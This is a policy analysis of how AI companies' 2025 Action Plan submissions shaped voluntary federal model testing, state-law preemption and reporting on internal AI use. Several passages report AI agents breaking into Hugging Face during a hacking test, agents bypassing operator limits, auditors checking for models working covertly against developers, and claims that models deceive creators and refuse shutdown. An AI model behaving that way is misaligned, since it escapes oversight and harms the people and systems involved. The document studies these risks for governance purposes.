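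The plan's reasoning helps explain why it chose partnership. It argues that because American models lead, the risks in them are a preview of what adversaries will soon have. On this view, officials study American models to learn about foreign threats and have less reason to police the companies that made them. The plan goes beyond testing by agreement in one place, where it suggests that regulators should "over time" explore using evaluations when they apply existing law. A bank regulator could then ask a bank that uses AI for test results, but this would affect frontier developers only through their customers.

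More companies signed up in 2026. Rallies' *Microsoft to Provide Early AI Model Access for 40+ U.S. Government Evaluations*, a short item for investors, reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI were giving CAISI early access to their models. It says more than 40 evaluations had been completed by then, some of them on unreleased models. That is an encouraging amount of testing, but the count does not show how many of the tests were on American models or whether any of them changed a release.

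ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* quotes Microsoft as saying that testing for national security risks "necessarily must be a collaborative endeavor with governments". Microsoft gave the same reason as the Forum, that governments have expertise companies lack. Microsoft and CAISI were to develop shared datasets and procedures to test models for unexpected behaviour and ways they could be misused.

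The tests became more informative. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it was the first product of Scale's partnership with the institute, which began in February 2025. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous.

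DualChem measures both what a model knows and whether it will answer. Anthropic's evidence on R1 did not measure both. Scale kept the questions private because models score higher on tests that have circulated widely.

### Voluntary testing after the summer of 2026

Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August 2026, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced American models. This was weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking part in a test of their hacking skills at the time, according to an August 2026 investigation by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do.

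CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework in September, so the public cannot judge it. The good reasons for keeping test questions secret don't apply to the procedure, and without it outsiders cannot tell who picks the models, whether the tests come before release, or what happens after a failure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs on faith in institutions alone.

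By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that the centre published that month with two security agencies, partly to carry out a recommendation of the Action Plan. The practices cover AI agents that take significant actions without instruction and so bypass the limits their operators set.

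The practices come closer than the 2025 submissions to specifying what should happen after a bad result. They call for operators to shut the agents down, preserve the evidence and check that their containment works before restarting. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that companies should bring in outside auditors, start or resume a training run only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, and tell the government about incidents and near-misses. Companies still decide whether to carry on, and whether to report unless a law requires it.

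Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an aggregator's version of a news story, reports that the centre had stopped publishing its regular safety assessments. A director who started in April lasted only days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The centre had 10 million dollars a year, much less than its British counterpart, and its staff had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. This account is second-hand, and the centre was still publishing guidance in October. But if it is right, the office that Anthropic had wanted to preserve was testing models without publishing the results.

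### The White House accord and the outside auditors

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit listed the companies that month as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord is voluntary and is not enforceable in court. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It thus adds private testing of developers' controls, which the 2025 submissions barely mentioned. Google's request for a private evaluation industry was the closest to it.

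OpenAI soon put this into practice. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and linked them to its commitments under the accord. OpenAI was under pressure when it announced the agreements, and in the same period California sued it over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Depending on the assessment, the four firms would see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and could question the researchers.

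Apollo would check whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR would examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire would study models during training. It would share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers but also publish them.

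This is deeper access than any of the six had offered the government in March 2025, and it begins before release. But OpenAI chose the evaluators, and ITPro doesn't mention any power to stop a training run or a launch. The evaluators can publish, which gives them some leverage over a company that cares about its reputation. According to Head Topics, the administration has not said how it will monitor such voluntary agreements.

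Private auditors with enough access and skill can look for signs that a model deceives its developers. They have more difficulty judging whether a model could help somebody build a nuclear weapon, because part of the necessary knowledge is classified. The companies gave this as their reason for wanting government testers.

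## What they asked for on overriding state laws

OpenAI and Google asked the federal government to override state rules on frontier models. Meta complained about such rules but, as far as the press accounts show, did not ask for an override, and Anthropic's submission does not mention the subject. In 2025 state legislatures were the most likely source of binding rules on frontier models, whereas the federal testing that the six companies proposed would have been voluntary.

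### How federal law displaces state law

The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Congress can say in a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Even if a statute does not mention state law, a court may set a state rule aside because a company cannot obey both laws, because the state rule obstructs Congress's purpose, or because Congress has regulated the subject so thoroughly that it left states no room. Federal agencies can also override state law through their regulations, but only with powers Congress has given them.

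Preemption nearly always starts with a federal statute, and in March 2025 none regulated the development of frontier models, so state laws on the subject had almost nothing to conflict with. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote to OpenAI's submission that preempting existing or future state laws "will require an act of Congress". The officials who read the submissions could recommend preemption in the AI Action Plan but could not enact it.

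Congress also has to decide what, if anything, replaces the state rules. Suppose a state requires developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, and Congress then passes a law that requires only the plan. If the federal law is a ceiling, the state's reporting duty disappears. If it is a floor, the duty survives because the state may be stricter. If Congress instead passes a moratorium, which bars states from regulating without setting a federal standard, the developer would owe neither the plan nor the reports. Politicians and companies call all of these preemption, so a company's support for "preemption" is ambiguous unless the company says what would replace the state laws.

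| Company | State laws it wanted to displace | What would replace them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | rules on frontier model security, for companies that join a partnership | the voluntary partnership |
| Google | laws that "affect frontier AI models" | a national framework, with few details |
| Meta | no request reported, only a complaint about fragmented rules | |
| Anthropic | subject not mentioned | |
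| Microsoft, Amazon | no request in the press summary | |

### OpenAI's bargain

Lehane put preemption first among OpenAI's proposals, as part of the reward for joining the voluntary federal partnership. The bargain would work like this:

1. Congress passes a statute that protects the companies taking part.
2. A company joins the partnership.
3. The company no longer has to obey state regulations "that focus on frontier model security".
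4. A company that stays out remains subject to those regulations.

Lehane does not spell out the last step, but it follows from his limiting the protection to "participating companies". The design is rather unusual because a state law would bind one developer and not its rival, depending on which had signed up with Commerce. Much of the partnership's value to developers would also come from avoiding state laws, so they would have less reason to join if there were none.

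His example of a law that companies needed protection from was California's SB 1047. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, the bill would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Critics feared its shutdown provision would harm open-source development, and they disliked its requirement that cloud companies monitor their customers. They also thought the fixed computing threshold would go out of date. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and in March 2025 no state had a comparable law in force, so OpenAI was asking for protection from laws that states might pass later.

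In return, the government would have received a commitment to testing that most of the leading companies, including OpenAI, had already made voluntarily under President Biden (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI could reply that a voluntary commitment can lapse, especially under a new president, and that a statute would make the partnership more secure. That is a reason to have a statute, but it doesn't explain why the statute should override state law.

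Lehane also argued that state laws give China an advantage because they are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. He is probably right about enforcement, since a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from DeepSeek, but a federal regulator would have nearly the same trouble. The argument therefore counts against regulating American developers at all, and gives little reason to prefer federal rules to state ones.

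### Google's framework and Meta's complaint

Google asked the administration to support federal preemption of "state-level laws that affect frontier AI models", calling this "properly a federal prerogative". Its wording is broader than OpenAI's. A state law on chatbots for children, or on hiring software, could affect a frontier model without being about the model's security. Google's heading and summary suggest that it mainly meant laws on developing such models, but if a statute used the wording of its request, companies could argue that it preempts other laws too.

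Google didn't tie the override to a partnership, so every developer would have benefited. It wanted to replace the state laws with a "unified national framework" focused on national security. It gave few details, but elsewhere in its submission it supported voluntary evaluations and asked the government to oppose several kinds of mandated disclosure. A framework based on those positions would have imposed very few duties. Google also wanted a national approach to privacy, complaining that privacy rules were fragmented too.

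Meta's position is harder to establish because the evidence is one line in a press summary. PYMNTS reports that Meta warned that fragmented state rules would raise compliance costs and stifle innovation. The same article says that Uber and the bank JPMorgan Chase asked for federal preemption, so it probably distinguishes between complaining about state rules and asking Washington to override them. Just Security also names Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, as explicit supporters of preemption, but does not name Meta, which may have left that request to others.

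Companies can also make requests through trade associations. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported that TechNet, a technology lobbying group, wanted a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models "until national standards are adopted". States would have had to stop immediately, with no deadline for Congress to act.

### What the 781 bills were

Lehane described the partnership as relief from the "781 and counting" state AI bills proposed that year, a number from a tracker kept by the consulting firm MultiState. IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* found that companies and trade groups often cited this tracker in their submissions, and that not all of the bills set requirements for the private sector. The bills were also only proposals, a little over two months into the year.

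Nobody seems to have published an exact count of how many of the 781 state bills OpenAI cited concerned the safety of frontier models. The closest substitute is an estimate by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who examined a later claim that there were more than 1,000 state AI bills. In *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"*, Adler found that roughly 40 per cent were not really about AI. About 90 per cent of the rest put no specific requirements on developers, and roughly 80 per cent of proposed state bills never become law. If the same proportions held for the 781 bills, about 470 were really about AI, about 47 of those put specific requirements on developers, and about nine of the 47 would become law. Adler would be surprised if more than 40 bills a year mattered for frontier development.

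These are one person's judgements about where to draw lines, but Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's OSTP and is on the other side of the debate, reached a similar result. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), an advocacy group, he thought only a few dozen of the 1,000 or so bills were substantive regulation. Inside Privacy's *State Legislatures Consider New Wave of 2025 AI Legislation* sorted many of the year's proposals into six categories, including frontier model safety, chatbots, automated decisions and data centre energy use.

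Far fewer bills passed. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counts 635 state AI bills in 2024, of which nearly 100 became law, or about one in six. For 2025 the totals disagree, probably because trackers differ over what counts as an AI bill:

- 131 laws from 1,134 bills, as counted by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group
- 150 laws, in a Stanford University report that Goodwin's *Congress, State Lawmakers Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) cites
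- 219 laws, according to the Consumer Federation of America, 62 per cent of them in states that Trump had won

Only two of these laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, dealt with frontier safety. Governors signed both after OpenAI sent its letter.

The figure of 781 is therefore a poor measure of the problem OpenAI wanted solved. It also overstates the scope of the remedy, because the protection Lehane requested would have covered only rules on frontier model security. A participating company would still have had to obey almost every other law on the list, including those on deepfakes, insurance claims and hiring.

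### The states' case and the companies' reply

Even a few state bills can matter a great deal if one passes in California, where many of the leading developers are based. Lawfare published a version of this argument, which is better than the argument based on the number of bills. SB 1047 would have regulated model development in California and so, in effect, across the whole country. A company cannot train a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state could set the terms for everyone, including people in other states who had no vote on the law.

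The strength of this argument depends on what the law requires. If a state limited how a company may train a model, the limit would affect the model everywhere. A duty to publish a safety plan or report an incident affects other states much less, and a company could often satisfy several states with one document. Adler asked critics who believe that state laws contradict each other to identify the contradictions. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, offered one at a debate in December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. That is a real difficulty, but it doesn't concern frontier models.

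Schruers also argued that conflicting rules hurt small businesses most and might lead them to withdraw from some states. This is a fair concern about laws that cover everyone who uses AI, but it hardly applies to the frontier bills, which usually exempt small companies. Utah's HB 286, for instance, covered developers that trained models using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as SB 1047, and put its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. States were partly copying one another, so their rules varied less than the companies feared.

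The trade group CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about 600 billion dollars through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About 561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which CCIA's economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. Because it covers state AI laws of every kind, it can't show what the few frontier laws cost.

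The states' main argument is that Congress has not acted. Doug Fiefia, the Republican legislator who wrote HB 286 and a former technology sales manager at Google, called the states "laboratories of democracy" that can try different rules and give Congress examples to build on. His bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. But he said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states should keep responsibility for children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He agreed with OpenAI and Google about which government should eventually regulate frontier models, but disagreed with them about what should happen until Congress acts. OpenAI and Google had asked Congress to displace the state rules without proposing federal duties for developers.

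### The ten-year moratorium and the Action Plan

Congress took up preemption within months. Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the year's large budget bill, with no federal standard to replace them. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had opposed the moratorium the month before in a guest essay in the New York Times. He thought it too blunt and argued that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, so a ten-year freeze would leave states unable to act and no national policy to fall back on. He asked for a federal transparency standard for frontier developers, which could then supersede state laws. Anthropic was therefore open to preemption once a federal standard was in place, a position it repeated in its statement on the Action Plan later in July.

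The evidence on OpenAI, Google and Meta concerns their aims more than the vote itself. In August, seven weeks after the Senate's decision, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that all three were pressing the White House and the Republican Congress to block states from regulating AI. By then Meta was also citing the number of state bills. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said in *Inside the AI race*, an interview that Axios published as sponsored content, that states had introduced something like 1,100 in 2025, and he warned that companies would find the patchwork hard to comply with. His count has the same weakness as OpenAI's.

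The Action Plan, which came out three weeks after the vote, did not preempt state laws. According to PYMNTS, the White House instead called for withholding certain federal funds from states with "overly burdensome" AI regulations. States could keep such laws if they were willing to lose the money. Federal officials would decide which laws were burdensome, so a legislator drafting a bill could not be sure whether it would put funding at risk. OpenAI and Google got some of the pressure on states that they wanted, but not the legal protection or the national framework.

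### The December 2025 order

Trump went further on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some funding from BEAD, a federal programme that pays for broadband networks.

The order could not cancel a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that the president lacks the authority to do so (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). A federal lawsuit can block a state law only if a judge finds that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought comment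 on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is preempted "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC also lacks the power to override state laws.

Federal pressure still had an effect before any court ruled on this. Colorado's 2024 act regulated AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as decisions on jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis had long thought it too complex, and a special session in August 2025 failed to revise it. The Justice Department and xAI then sued. In May 2026 Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice, which EPIC said removed many safety and testing requirements. Colorado might have weakened the law anyway, given the local opposition, so the lawsuits may be only part of the reason for the change.

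In Utah the administration needed only a letter to stop HB 286. The White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee unanimously, but it then died in the Senate. HB 286 was much closer than Colorado's act to the kind of state law that OpenAI and Google had wanted overridden.

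### Congress in 2026

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state AI laws. The most developed response was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released on 4 June by two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have preempted certain state laws on AI development for three years. The law firm Goodwin describes the draft as nationalising the approach to frontier models that was emerging in several states. In return for the temporary override, companies would have faced federal rules modelled on the state ones, which neither OpenAI nor Google had suggested in 2025.

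People who wanted stronger rules objected to the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said. Supporters could answer that three years is much shorter than ten, and that companies would have federal duties during that time.

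On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which applies only to developers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws and make rules on deployers and users, the protection of minors, and their own purchasing. This is close in scope to what OpenAI had asked for, but it would protect every developer, not just volunteers.

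On 19 November Trahan released a summary that turns the most important part, Section 9(b), into a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. She had not published the full text by the end of the month. Under a floor, somebody has to decide which law is more protective, and that can be disputed. One state might demand incident reports sooner than the federal act but from fewer companies, and a developer could reasonably argue that the state's rule was weaker. Butler favoured building on the strongest state protections and letting the courts settle direct conflicts.

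The companies' own requests had also changed. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes a body that could guide requirements for how developers handle risks, verify their security practices and incident plans before public release, and oversee annual independent audits of their procedures. This is far more than the "unified national framework" of March 2025 contained. It also gives Google a better case for overriding state laws, because Congress would have something to put in their place. A federal minimum standard would still not give Google the uniformity it asked for, because developers would also have to meet any stricter state law.

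The midterm elections made a federal floor, which states can exceed, more likely than a ceiling. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Bills that the old Congress has not passed lapse when the new one meets in January 2027, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress. Democrats also gained six governorships, and Fiefia, newly elected to the Utah Senate, planned to bring his bill back.

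## Whether any company proposed reporting its internal use of AI

There is no evidence that any of the six companies asked the White House in March 2025 to have developers report how they use AI internally. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google certainly did not, because they published their complete submissions and none contains the proposal. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon probably did not either, but the only evidence of their requests is press accounts and one joint text.

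To count as such a proposal, a request would have to ask developers to tell officials or the public at least one of these things:

- which models they run internally, including models they have not released
- what their staff use those models for
- how much of the company's AI research and engineering the models do

A proposal for voluntary or confidential reporting would count. For example, a company could have suggested in one sentence that the Commerce Department ask frontier developers each quarter which unreleased models they use in-house and roughly how much research those models do.

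Reports on internal use show what a company does with a model, whereas tests show only what the model can do. A developer may leave a very capable model unused until it finishes the safety checks, while using a moderately capable one to write thousands of lines of code a day. Officials who saw only test results could miss that a developer had begun using AI to speed up its own research. They also wouldn't know whether a model with undiscovered flaws was helping to build its successor, which is a risk even if the company never sells either model.

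Any scheme for reporting internal AI use would need careful definitions, because training a model also involves running it. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model generates large amounts of text. Anthropic relied on this fact when it asked for controls on Nvidia's H20 chip, which is good at generating text. A scheme that measured only the computing a developer spends on running models would therefore count ordinary training together with research automation.

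### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the joint response

Neither Platformer's account of Meta's submission nor PYMNTS's summary of all three companies' requests mentions reporting on internal use of AI. Either could have left out a minor request, but an offer to report internal use would have been surprising. Platformer's columnist would probably have noticed one, since he complained that the companies' comments contained long wish lists of liabilities and laws to avoid. The complete submissions are in NITRD's public archive and would show whether any company made such an offer.

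All six companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, whose three-page response of 14 March mentions neither internal use nor automated research. This omission is weak evidence of what the members thought about reporting, because research automation is outside the Forum's remit. The Forum concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and on advanced cyberattacks.

### The nearest passages in Anthropic's submission

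Anthropic closed by asking for ways to encourage companies to share more about how they develop and test their models. This could have covered research automation, since a model that writes much of the code for its successor is part of how the company develops that successor. But Anthropic did not mention research automation, and a company could have answered in good faith by describing only its training data, safety tests and security. The request also did not cover internal uses unrelated to building models, such as an AI agent with access to the company's payroll or security systems.

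Anthropic also wanted the Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence to study advanced security requirements for "highly agentic models", which carry out long tasks with little supervision. This request is the last in a list on protecting American AI labs, and the others deal mainly with spies, thieves and foreign rivals. This one also covers keeping "sufficient control" over the models themselves. It is the part of the submission closest to the concern behind reporting internal use, because a lab's own agents are among the first that would need to be controlled.

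A thorough study would have to ask developers how they run such agents in-house. But Anthropic was asking the government to do research, and the researchers could have written their report without any developer disclosing anything. The requirements were only ones that "may become appropriate" later.

Anthropic's proposed survey questions seem closest to actual reporting of internal AI use. Anthropic wanted the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey to ask companies what types of AI they use and for which tasks, distinguishing large language models from other AI. Since AI developers are also businesses, a developer might have received the survey and had to describe its own use of AI.

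The government would still have learned very little about frontier developers from Anthropic's suggested survey questions. The Census Bureau must keep individual companies' answers confidential, so it would have published the replies of half a dozen AI companies only as part of the totals for the software industry. The answers would have shown that a company used a language model to write software, but not whether that model was unreleased or whether the software was used to train the model's successor. The data would have been adequate for Anthropic's purpose, which was to track changes in jobs and economic growth.

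Anthropic's Economic Index, launched a month earlier, matched data on how people used Claude with O*NET, a federal catalogue of occupations and their tasks. Applying the same method to a developer's own researchers could have measured research automation by showing which of their tasks had moved to the model. Anthropic recommended collecting more task data across the economy but did not suggest collecting it separately for AI developers.

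Officials might also have learned of an unreleased model through government testing, since Anthropic wanted them to be able to assess "any powerful AI system". Testing would have shown them how well the model wrote code, but not how much code the company was using it to write.

### OpenAI on the speed of progress

The closest OpenAI came to this subject was a remark by Lehane to the White House. The last of his three "scaling principles" is that the calendar time it takes to improve an AI model keeps decreasing. As evidence, he cited benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. He wrote that computers used to beat people on a benchmark 20 years after its introduction, then five, and now one to two. This supports the claim only loosely, because it measures how long tests last, and researchers may have started writing tests closer to what models could already do.

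The remark becomes more interesting beside Lehane's first principle, which relates a model's intelligence to the resources used to train and run it:

intelligence ≈ log(resources)

On this formula, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. A company that multiplied its resources by ten every two years would therefore gain intelligence at a constant pace. For the pace to increase, its resources would have to multiply at an increasing rate, or something else would have to help, such as better methods or AI that does part of the research. Lehane's second principle, that the cost of a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year, suggests that better methods do help.

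Lehane did not say which cause was at work. An official who read the passage closely might usefully have asked whether OpenAI's models were speeding up its research, but the passage describes a trend and contains no request. Lehane concluded that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most work, would bring the country more freedom, productivity and innovation.

OpenAI asked the government to reduce barriers to companies' "internal work" in national security fields. It gave no examples, but a likely one is testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon, since legal limits on sensitive information can get in the way. OpenAI did not propose any duty to report this work.

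### Google's objection to checkpoints

Google wrote that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models. It could have accepted a quarterly report on internal use without contradicting itself, even though internal use occurs largely during development. The statement comes from a passage about foreign rules that hinder American companies, and a checkpoint normally means a place where a company has to stop and wait for permission, which a quarterly report doesn't require.

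Its objection to mandated disclosures that reveal trade secrets would have been a better reason to refuse. A detailed account of how models help with research could show rivals where a company saves time and which of its experiments are working. An estimate of the overall share of work that models do would reveal much less, especially if it were confidential.

The documentation that Google wanted developers to give deployers would not have told outsiders about internal use, because a developer using its own model in-house is also the deployer. Google's rule that liability follows control would make that developer responsible for any harm, since it controls every step. That is a sensible way to assign blame after an accident, but it would not inform outsiders beforehand.

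Elsewhere in its submission, Google recommended that federal agencies keep their guidelines on "cataloging and monitoring AI use" for national security. It did not propose similar guidelines for the companies that make the models.

### What research and advocacy groups asked for

If the companies had a private reason to avoid the subject, groups without that reason might have raised it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a non-profit research group, came fairly close. In its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), the institute wanted NIST to extend its standards for testing dangerous capabilities beyond cyberattacks and weapons to other areas, including automated AI research and development, deception by models and collusion between AI agents. It also listed automated AI research and development among the subjects on which the government should fund better tests.

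By 14 March 2025 the White House had at least one submission in favor of measuring research automation. The institute wanted to measure models' ability, though. A NIST test might establish that a model can finish a week of research engineering unaided, but it would not show whether the developer is using one copy for such work or ten thousand.

The institute also wanted NIST to collect views on how to report security-critical information about frontier systems, and wanted agencies to reach agreements with developers for early access to models. Either measure could later have been extended to internal use. The institute was willing to support compulsory reporting, since it wanted the Commerce Department to require cloud companies to report their dealings with Chinese customers.

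The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) made 26 recommendations, two of which concern events inside AI companies. It proposed a confidential channel for developers to voluntarily tell policymakers about dangerous or harmful behaviour by AI. It also wanted to protect employees who report dangerous activities through proper channels, even if those activities are not clearly illegal, because the big labs "operate in great secrecy". The group pointed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's system for receiving such allegations.

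These measures would help most when something goes wrong, for instance if an unreleased agent damaged the company's systems or an engineer thought managers were ignoring warnings about it. They would not produce regular reports on normal use. An employee who sees a model write good training code has no danger to report, even though the government might want to know about it.

The Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) listed third-party national security audits first. Its executive summary warns that advanced models deceive their creators and refuse orders to shut down, dangers that can arise inside a developer before a model is released. Audits with a broad enough scope could have examined how staff used unreleased models. The summary describes their purpose as understanding threats and verifying the security of leading technologies, which leaves unclear whether they would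 have covered internal use.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, wanted federal agencies to provide something much like a report on internal use. Under an executive order that Trump signed in 2020, agencies publish inventories of their current and planned uses of AI, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. Agencies listed 2,133 uses in 2024. The center wanted the Action Plan to build on these inventories and officials to review whether they could declassify some of those kept by national security agencies.

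Officials therefore already had a working example of such a document. Each entry tells the public that a particular organisation uses AI for a particular purpose. A private company that published a similar list would face a problem that a government agency doesn't, because competitors would read it. That is a reason to send the list to officials in confidence. None of these four groups suggested doing so, but the White House published more than 10,000 comments, so another respondent may have.

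### An invented case: the model that writes training code

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 January and does not release it. From then until the end of June, the model writes a third of the code for training the company's next model, which is due to start training in August. The table shows what the government would have learned during those six months under each company's proposal, and under the reporting duty that Trump had revoked, assuming Commerce had finished its rule.

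| Arrangement | Would officials know that the model exists? | Would they know that it writes a third of the code? |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce's unfinished rule | yes, if training took more than 10²⁶ operations | only if they asked |
| Anthropic | if the company shared it or offered it for testing | only if the disclosure standard covered AI-written code |
| OpenAI | if the company joined the partnership and mentioned it | only if the company volunteered it |
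| Google | if the company volunteered it for evaluation | no |
| Frontier Model Forum | if the company volunteered it for testing before release | no |
| Meta | no, since it publishes weights at release | no |
| Microsoft, Amazon | no relevant request in press accounts | |

The public would have learned nothing in those six months under any of the proposals. A company that released the model in July could have described the episode in its model card, but Google, which recommended model cards, did not ask that they include such episodes.

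Commerce's rule would have done best, though slowly. On 15 April the company would have told BIS about its large training runs and its plans for the next six months, including the August run. If BIS had sent questions that same day, the company's answers would have been due on 15 May, four and a half months after it started using the model. BIS would have learned about the code only if an official had asked what was writing it.

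A model that specialises in programming may be small enough to fall below the rule's threshold, in which case the company would not have had to report it directly. But the rule could also have unintentionally revealed such internal tools, through BIS's questions about the much larger models they helped to build.

OpenAI's proposed partnership would have relied on each participating company to decide what was worth reporting. A model's excellent coding ability would probably have counted as a capability to report. But the company might not have regarded the model's effect on its own engineering schedule as a risk, particularly if the work was going well.

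Under Anthropic's proposals, officials who tested the model would know that it was good at programming and could reasonably guess that its developer was using it, but they would not know how much. An annual business survey might not have reached the company until the six months were over.

An official who learned that a model writes a third of a company's code would still not know how much it speeds up research. Suppose that writing code takes 30 per cent of the research team's time and that the model's third takes the team no effort. The team saves 10 per cent of its time and works about 11 per cent faster. If writing code takes 60 per cent of the time, the team saves 20 per cent and works 25 per cent faster. If it has to spend half of the saved time checking the model's work, the gains in speed fall to about 5 and 11 per cent. The same figure could therefore mean a modest convenience or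 a considerable acceleration, so a useful report would also have to cover how much time staff save and how carefully they review what the model writes.

The companies have a fair point here, because in March 2025 there was no agreed measure of research automation, and a company that proposed reporting it would have had to invent one. But Commerce asked for red-team results in its rule even though the science of such tests was also young.

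### Innocent reasons for the silence

The simplest explanation is that internal use was not among the topics in the National Science Foundation's notice. A company might think reporting on it is a good idea and still rank it below power supplies, export controls and copyright.

This explanation is weak because state law was not on the list either, yet OpenAI made preempting state law its first proposal. Companies were evidently willing to raise unlisted subjects they cared about. Lack of space doesn't explain much either, since Anthropic used only ten of the 15 pages allowed and Google 12. OpenAI filled all 15, but used some of that space to discuss regional training programmes for electricians.

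Another explanation is that research automation looked distant. In March 2025 an engineer using a coding assistant at an AI company was doing much the same work as an engineer using one at a bank, so a report on it might have seemed pointless. Anthropic described Claude as a "co-pilot" that its customers used for software development and scientific research, which suggests a helper with a person in charge.

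For Anthropic, though, the explanation conflicts with its own forecast that Nobel-level AI could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. Such systems would be expert in computer science and would work alone on complex tasks for days or weeks, much as a capable employee would, so an AI company would have an obvious use for them. The reporting requirement Biden ordered had still not become a final rule nearly 15 months later, so a government that wanted reports in time had to start almost immediately.

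OpenAI and Google gave no date for such systems, but both wrote of progress towards artificial general intelligence and described AI speeding up science. OpenAI had just brought 1,500 scientists together with the Energy Department's national laboratories to use its tools, and Google wanted more federal money for AI-driven discovery. AI that speeds up science could also speed up AI research. Some of the companies had already made this connection in their safety frameworks, which treated research automation as a danger to watch for.

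The other respondents' submissions are better evidence that the companies had innocent reasons for not proposing reports on internal use. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy & Technology had no unreleased models to hide, and they did not propose such reports either. If silence was common among respondents with nothing to conceal, a company's silence is weak evidence of concealment. Internal use was probably not yet a standard topic in Washington policy debates.

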